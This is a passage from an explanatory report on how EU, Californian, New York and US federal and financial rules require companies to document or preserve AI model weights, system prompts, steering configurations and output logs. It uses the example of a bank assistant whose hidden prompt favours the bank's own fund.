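None of this evidence goes to the consumer group, because authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. A customer can use data protection law to ask the bank for a copy of her own personal data, which should include her conversation if the bank still has it. It is debatable whether that data includes the campaign note added to her prompt, because the note isn't about her, although a record that she was in the experiment group is about her.

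### Documentation of general-purpose models

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have had other duties since 2 August 2025, which the 2026 amendments did not delay. Under Article 53, they must document the model's architecture, size, training methods, data and computing resources, and supply this to the AI Office on request. They must also give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also describe their fine-tuning where applicable. Article 55 requires these makers to document and report serious incidents.

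This documentation mainly records the weights and how they were produced. The bank's fine-tuning would probably not require it, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training on a few thousand transcripts uses a tiny fraction of that. The maker of the bank's open-weight model may be exempt as well, since freely licensed models without systemic risk don't need this documentation.

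The Code of Practice covers system prompts. The Commission published this voluntary set of commitments in July 2025 to help companies comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. In it, the company explains how it intends the model to behave, and the Code lists the system prompt as part of that explanation. xAI signed this chapter but not the other two. The AI Office may be able to read a prompt that outsiders can't find on GitHub. But companies report only periodically, so an edit that lasted from 3 AM until the afternoon might never appear in a report.

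The Code's transparency chapter calls for signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. An overseer could compare those versions to see how the company's description of the model had changed.

### Altering a system after a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and then investigate them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a loan assistant could qualify, but a savings assistant nudging people towards an expensive fund probably wouldn't, even if it were high-risk.

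The Article also helps preserve evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not conduct any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds a discriminatory line in the prompt may want to delete it from the live system to see whether the results improve. Under this rule, the bank should tell the authority before doing so, or run the experiment on a copy.

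Article 73 is in some tension with Article 20, which requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately. Read strictly, Article 73 restricts only changes made as part of an investigation, so it might not prohibit an emergency repair. The safest course is to copy the weights, prompt, index, serving code and logs, then notify the authority before making the repair, although Article 73 doesn't require the copy. The copy matters most for a prompt stored in a database field or a vector loaded by name, since a repair can overwrite either.

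There is also some doubt about when Article 73 applies. The 2026 amendments delayed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The natural reading is that nobody has to report under it until those rules apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then.

### California and New York

The American state laws on advanced AI are much narrower. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that fine-tunes a small open-weight model is far below the computing threshold.

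A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it counts later fine-tuning towards a model's computing total and defines a model weight as a number adjusted through training. Its wording therefore fits changes to the weights best. A company could probably rewrite a system prompt, replace a document index or add a steering vector computed from averages without publishing anything new.

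The definition of a critical safety incident has the same focus. It includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. A secret edit to the system prompt with the same result would not meet that description, though the incident might qualify under another heading, such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would almost certainly not have been reportable.

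New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers of frontier models, and it creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The amended Act follows California's wording much more closely.

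| Law | Incident | Time allowed for the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Critical infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days after becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
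| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |

Incident reports under California's SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. They don't have to include the prompt, the retrieved documents or the serving configuration. If a developer removes sensitive passages from a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule preserves what the developer wrote about its model and doesn't require a record of the system that was running.

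### Federal contracts and system prompts

American federal purchasing rules mention system prompts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, vendors should be able to meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documentation. The order also directs the government to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

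The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, turned this into guidance in December 2025. At a minimum, the office asks for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, material for users, and a way for them to send feedback. Agencies can ask for more information about how a vendor shapes the model's answers, including system prompts.

The order thus works best for written instructions, the mechanism that a non-specialist can read most easily. It would help an agency find an instruction to take a political side, but it would be much less help in finding the same slant in the weights. The agency would learn of a steering vector only if it thought to ask for "other relevant documentation" about one. The disclosure also goes out of date unless the contract requires notice of later edits.

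### How broker-dealers keep records

Older financial rules are stricter about evidence, though they don't mention language models. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep the business communications they send and receive. They must keep these records for at least three years, and the records must be easy to access for the first two. In 2024 FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. An American broker-dealer that ran the savings assistant should expect to keep both the customer's question and the reply.

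The rule also requires firms to store electronic records in one of two ways. A firm can use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase or, since 2023, keep an audit trail of every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. The trail must make it possible to recreate the original record. An overseer investigating the bank's prompt would want the same kind of trail for the prompt.

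But the rule applies to communications and other listed records, and it is unclear whether a system prompt is one of these. The original wording includes internal messages about the firm's business. The instruction "mention our own fund first" is arguably such a message, much like a memo from a sales manager to the advisers. One could also argue that it isn't, because the firm wrote it for software and never sent it to a person. Steering vectors and weights are even harder to describe as communications.

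The brochure leaves the best trail. FINRA requires firms to keep a copy of material they distribute to ordinary investors, with the dates of first and last use and the name of any supervisor who gave the required approval. An investigator could probably find out who approved the brochure, but might find no record of the ranking rule that moved it up to second place.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report goes further and suggests, as good practice, that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. A firm that did this could answer most questions about fine-tuning and prompts, provided it logged the full rendered input and not just what the customer typed.

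### Deletion rules and the ChatGPT preservation order

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart let an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to delete their data, though exceptions include data it needs to meet a legal duty or deal with a legal claim. Logs required by the AI Act should fall under the legal-duty exception. A bank would have a much weaker case for keeping every savings conversation for ten years in case somebody wanted to investigate.

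These aims came into sharp conflict in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times and other news organisations accuse the company of using their articles unlawfully, and they wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. They argued that people who used it to get round paywalls might be especially likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

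OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so the order overrode a promise it had made to its users. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu products or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that it was far too broad and conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

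For European users, the exception for legal duties wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because it covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, and an American court order doesn't create one. The exception for legal claims fits better, but it is doubtful that it could justify keeping the chats of millions of people with no connection to the case. The American court didn't have to decide that question.

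In October 2025 Judge Wang approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September. The company still had to keep what it had already saved, and to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. The parties then disputed who could read the logs. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

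The order preserved a huge number of answers, but its wording, "output log data", doesn't naturally include the old checkpoints, system prompts or steering configurations that produced them. This hardly mattered to the publishers, who were looking for copied text. Someone suing the bank over its fund recommendations would need to ask for the configuration as well.

American court rules would support such a request. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and a judge can impose sanctions if it fails to do so and the information is permanently lost. Because the duty applies to any relevant electronic information, it covers all four mechanisms. But it begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. If the bank received its first complaint in June, it would have to keep the June prompt, index and vector, but it might already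 have lawfully deleted the March versions.
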